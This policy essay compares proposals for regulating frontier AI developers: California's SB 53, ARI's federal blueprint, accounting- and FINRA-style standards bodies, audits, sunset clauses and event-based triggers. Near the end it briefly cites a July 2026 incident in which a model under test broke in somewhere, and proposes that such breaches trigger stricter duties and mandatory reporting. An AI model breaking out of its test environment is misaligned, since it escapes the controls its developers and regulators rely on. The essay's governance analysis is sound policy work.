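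But flexibility also let Anthropic drop its pause commitment. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that under SB 53, a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Anthropic has since proposed giving a federal agency more power than SB 53 gives California.

ARI wants the government to set binding minimum standards, using evidence from company practice, official testing and independent research. Its blueprint would allow those standards to go beyond what companies have shown to be feasible. If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator could require the others to adopt it, whereas SB 53 lets them ignore it.

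An agency can also impose a mistake on everyone at once, and a government can misuse that power. The administration has been holding up model releases based on criteria it has not published, which ARI cites as a reason for clear rules and court review. Those are a reasonable answer to misuse, but they don't provide the technical staff an agency needs.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, would have independent experts write the standards, as in American accounting. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises the standards of a private board, and by law it must consider whether such a body keeps its standards current as business changes. Under this arrangement, standards can change without new legislation, and the companies that must follow them don't write them.

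Accountants, though, had about four decades to work out their standards before the Financial Accounting Standards Board took over in 1973. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies to report their finances but left the details to the profession. AI has no comparable profession outside the companies that develop it.

A version with more industry control is already gaining support. Lawfare reports that Google proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the federally supervised organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body of this kind, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan. A body funded by five developers would look more like NERC, the electricity industry's rule-maker, than like the accounting board, and it would need a regulator as strong as FERC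 above it.

Schuett and colleagues propose that the law start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and add more specific rules as safety practices mature and the state hires experts. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how companies follow the principles, perhaps with officials based permanently in developers' offices. This approach accounts for both regulators' lack of knowledge and companies' incentive to spend too little on safety.

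Moving from principles to rules is difficult because, by the time regulators are ready to write rules, companies, lawyers and auditors may have settled what "acceptable" means, much as employers settled what a fair grievance procedure looked like. Regulation also doesn't always start with principles. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation largely went the other way, with in-house experts writing concrete rules that regulators later made more principle-based.

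California has not really tried this approach, because it set no standard of acceptable risk and arranged no close oversight. The RFID case gives some support to Schuett and colleagues and also to ARI, because regulators could recognise a poor method but could not make companies use the improved one.

### Devices that could keep early practice from hardening

Federal legislation could make today's practice much harder to change. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* warns against "locking today's industry structure into law". Yet according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would write recent state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law. Those state laws already draw on company frameworks. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could revise its law fairly quickly, but ARI notes that Congress can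 take years to amend a statute even when most people agree on the change.

#### Minimum content

ARI's blueprint lists five kinds of risk, and regulators could add to the list but not remove any. For each, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why the tests are sufficient, set thresholds in terms of test results or model behaviour, and state when it will notify the government. The developer would also have to set conditions for stopping development or release.

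If every framework had to contain measurable thresholds, a company could no longer make a breach harder to prove by leaving out checkable numbers. But it could still meet the requirement with a threshold that is too high, so somebody has to judge whether the thresholds are adequate.

#### Limits on weakening

A rule against weakening could apply to each company's framework or to a common minimum. If it applied to frameworks, companies would have a reason to promise less at the start. ARI applies it to the federal minimum, so a company would lose nothing by promising more. Regulators could relax a technical requirement as safety science advanced, but not in a way that reduced the public's margin of safety. Comparing margins of safety, however, requires measurements that the field doesn't yet have.

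Requiring advance notice might work better than banning companies from weakening promises that go above the minimum. SB 53 lets a company explain a material change after making it. Advance notice would let officials and critics respond before the weaker version took effect.

#### Scheduled review

Even supporters of a light law want it updated regularly. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier". California already requires annual recommendations on this, but the legislature can ignore them. Under ARI's plan, a regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle. Developers would also report, every quarter and within four business days of a major change, how far AI had automated their research, because automated research could advance AI faster than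 the regulator revises the standards.

The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date prevents a bad rule from lasting by default, but it also lets a good one lapse if Congress deadlocks, and opponents would only need to block the renewal. Nine years is about three times as long as company frameworks have existed. A safer design would require a vote but keep the rules in place until Congress replaced them.

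#### Audits

Illinois's auditors will check whether a company followed its framework. ARI calls this compliance assurance and distinguishes it from adequacy assurance, which examines whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors could eventually share the compliance work, but only the government would judge adequacy. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have given that judgement to licensed private verifiers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. The approach would also give private organisations the most important decision, so their independence would matter a great deal.

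ARI would pass auditors' fees through a government-run fund, rotate the auditors, and cap the share of revenue that each could earn from one developer. With only five developers, an auditor that served them all equally would get 20% of its audit income from each, so a cap below 20% would force it to find other business. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. Government examiners look more practical for the next few years.

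#### A target that triggers legislation

Germany's target worked because it had a number, a date and a written promise to act. A percentage makes little sense for five AI developers, since each would count for 20 percentage points. A similar target could also encourage developers to do just enough to avoid a law, and legislators to wait for the deadline while the technology changed.

An event might be a better trigger for stricter duties. If California had provided in 2025 that a break-in by a model under test would bring such duties into force, the July 2026 incident would have triggered them without a new bill. Companies would then have a strong reason to conceal such incidents, so the law would also have to require them to report these incidents. SB 53 did not require a report of the July break-in.
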